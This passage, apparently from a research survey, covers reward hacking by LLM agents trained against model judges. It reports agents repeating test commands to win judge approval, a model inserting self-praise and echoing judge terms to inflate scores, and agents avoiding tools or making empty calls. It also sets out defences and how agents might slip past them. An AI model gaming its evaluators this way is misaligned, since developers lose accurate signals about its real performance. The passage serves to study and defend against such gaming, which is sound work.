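In a successful attempt, a flag can lower the reward by as much as 2.5 points. The penalty is much less effective against gaming when every attempt fails. If repeating a test leads the judge to approve a stage, the repeated command receives −1.0, while an honest step in a rejected stage receives −1.2. If the judge rejected that stage in most other attempts, the group mean is close to −1.2, so the repeated command gets a positive advantage. The trained agent showed almost none of the flagged behaviour, so the large penalties in successful attempts were apparently enough to discourage it.

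Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, reviewed 5,912 of the judge's stage verdicts from training and disagreed with 4.8% of them. A common cause was that the judge received only part of a long record. The judge may still be vulnerable to gaming despite this low average error rate, because an agent that finds one type of mistake the judge makes can trigger it repeatedly.

### Self-praise

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a more direct attempt to influence a judge. The Qwen Team trained a model to simulate the environments in which agents work by predicting what a terminal, website or app would return in response to an agent's command. The model is not itself a tool-using agent, but a judge scored its output in much the same way, rating each prediction from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factuality and consistency.

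The model learned to raise its scores without making the simulation more accurate. It inserted praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

The team applied three remedies. They combined the judge's score with a program's right-or-wrong verdict in a ratio of 9 to 1. They instructed the judge to require an exact match where only one value is correct. They also gave the judge only the prediction extracted from the output, without the model's reasoning.

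The program's check alone probably could not have stopped the gaming. The judge's score and the program's score both go up to 25. If the 9:1 ratio means a weighted average, praise that raises the judge's score by 5 points adds 4.5 to the reward, while failing the program's check subtracts only 2.5. Hiding the reasoning from the judge would not be enough, since the model put the praise in the prediction. The exact-match rule directly addresses praise in the prediction, but only where there is one correct value to compare with.

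### Limiting what a judge can pay

Two other groups reduced the reward available for pleasing a judge. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, trained an agent to answer questions about medical images. A fixed set of judges checks whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the answer follows from the earlier reasoning and tool calls. The reward is

R = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

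where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong diagnosis with a persuasive argument therefore earns no more than a wrong diagnosis with a poor one. When every answer in a group is right and well formatted, though, the judges' scores determine the whole update, so the agent can still gain by making a correct answer look better supported than it is.

In FaithEyes, where the model inspects its own image crops, Wang and colleagues varied the weight on the tool reward. Accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.2 and fell at higher weights, especially on reasoning tasks. They explain that a higher weight makes the tool reward compete with accuracy, so the agent gives up some right answers to make calls that the judge will score highly. The agent still made about one call per question at higher weights, because the tool reward depends on a share of the calls rather than their number.

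### When gating removes the signal

Of the defences above, gating on the outcome has the best direct evidence, but it works badly on tasks that the agent almost always fails. When every attempt in a group fails, a gated bonus adds nothing, so the agent can't learn which failed attempts were better. In FaithEyes, gating the tool reward led the agent to almost stop using tools.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero and gating on correctness when an agent games a reward with several parts. These recommendations can conflict on a hard task, because the gate can bring back the zero rewards that partial credit was meant to fix.

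One compromise is to give part of the bonus for a partly correct answer, as LexiHorizon does. Another is to reward useful work in failed attempts but keep the total reward below that of any correct answer, as Singh and colleagues did for their search agent. Agents can still game the process reward when every attempt in a group fails, because the attempts are then compared only on that reward. Lean4AgenticRL accepts this risk to get a learning signal from those groups.

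A gate also needs a reliable test of the answer. Dariani and colleagues added an answer score that required exact numerical values. Only 57% of the agent's reported numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. Training was less stable with this score than with any of their other F1 versions. A gate this strict would have withheld the bonus from many answers that were essentially right.

### When penalties teach avoidance

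A reward term that can only subtract points is hard to exploit through extra activity, because it never goes above zero. But an agent that does nothing also gets zero, which may be the highest score available.

*S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that uses tools to examine scientific images. The original tool score was perfect when the model made no calls, and the model learned never to use a tool. GRPO cancels out any constant shared by the whole group, so this score works just like a penalty. A bonus that an agent can earn by doing nothing can therefore still lead it to avoid tools.

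The revised score gives no credit for zero calls, full credit for one, and less with each further call, plus a separate bonus for using any tool. With this score, the model stopped avoiding its tools. However, the score also rewards one call on questions that need none, so the model may learn to make a single needless call instead.

Lean4AgenticRL handles avoidance better because it penalises steps without an action and still requires the agent to complete its stages to earn the judge's approval. CodeVision likewise pairs its penalties with rewards for using the tools that an image requires. Penalties seem safest when another part of the reward makes the useful action worth taking.

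### What hiding the reasoning misses

An agent's reasoning cannot sway a judge that is not shown it. But some judges need the reasoning, such as the one Long and colleagues used to check whether their agent used the information it found. Agents can also mislead a judge through their actions. The repeated test commands in Lean4AgenticRL would still look like diligence to a judge shown only the commands.

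LexiHorizon lets its judge see the answer but tells it to treat the answer as untrusted data and ignore any instructions inside. This may stop crude attempts to game the reward, such as a request for full marks. It is less likely to stop praise or a misleading display of effort, because these contain no instructions to ignore.

Removing the judge and all the shaping terms would avoid these problems, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues give for rewarding their customer-service agent only for completing the task. However, OpenReward's model stopped searching when rewarded only for accuracy. Agents rewarded only for format and answers can also ignore what their tools return, as in the tool-call hacking that Ma and colleagues describe.

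### Checking with a measure outside the reward

The training reward does not reliably show whether an agent is gaming it, because successful gaming raises the reward. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers therefore need at least one measure that the agent has not trained on.

In the Lean4AgenticRL run without the programmed checks, the number of repeated commands was not part of the reward, and it revealed the gaming. In the run with the checks, that number was part of the reward. It fell to almost zero, which shows that the agent learned to avoid the patterns covered by the checks, but the agent could have found others, such as making a trivial edit to a file between two identical tests. The higher score on SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that the checks helped, because the agent did not train on those problems.

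A developer who measures only accuracy can also miss gaming. An agent can run a search before every correct answer and ignore the results without losing accuracy. To detect this, the developer would need to count the agent's calls, or change a search result and see whether the answer changes. If the developer then adds that measure to the reward, they need a different one for the next audit, because the agent may learn to game the first.
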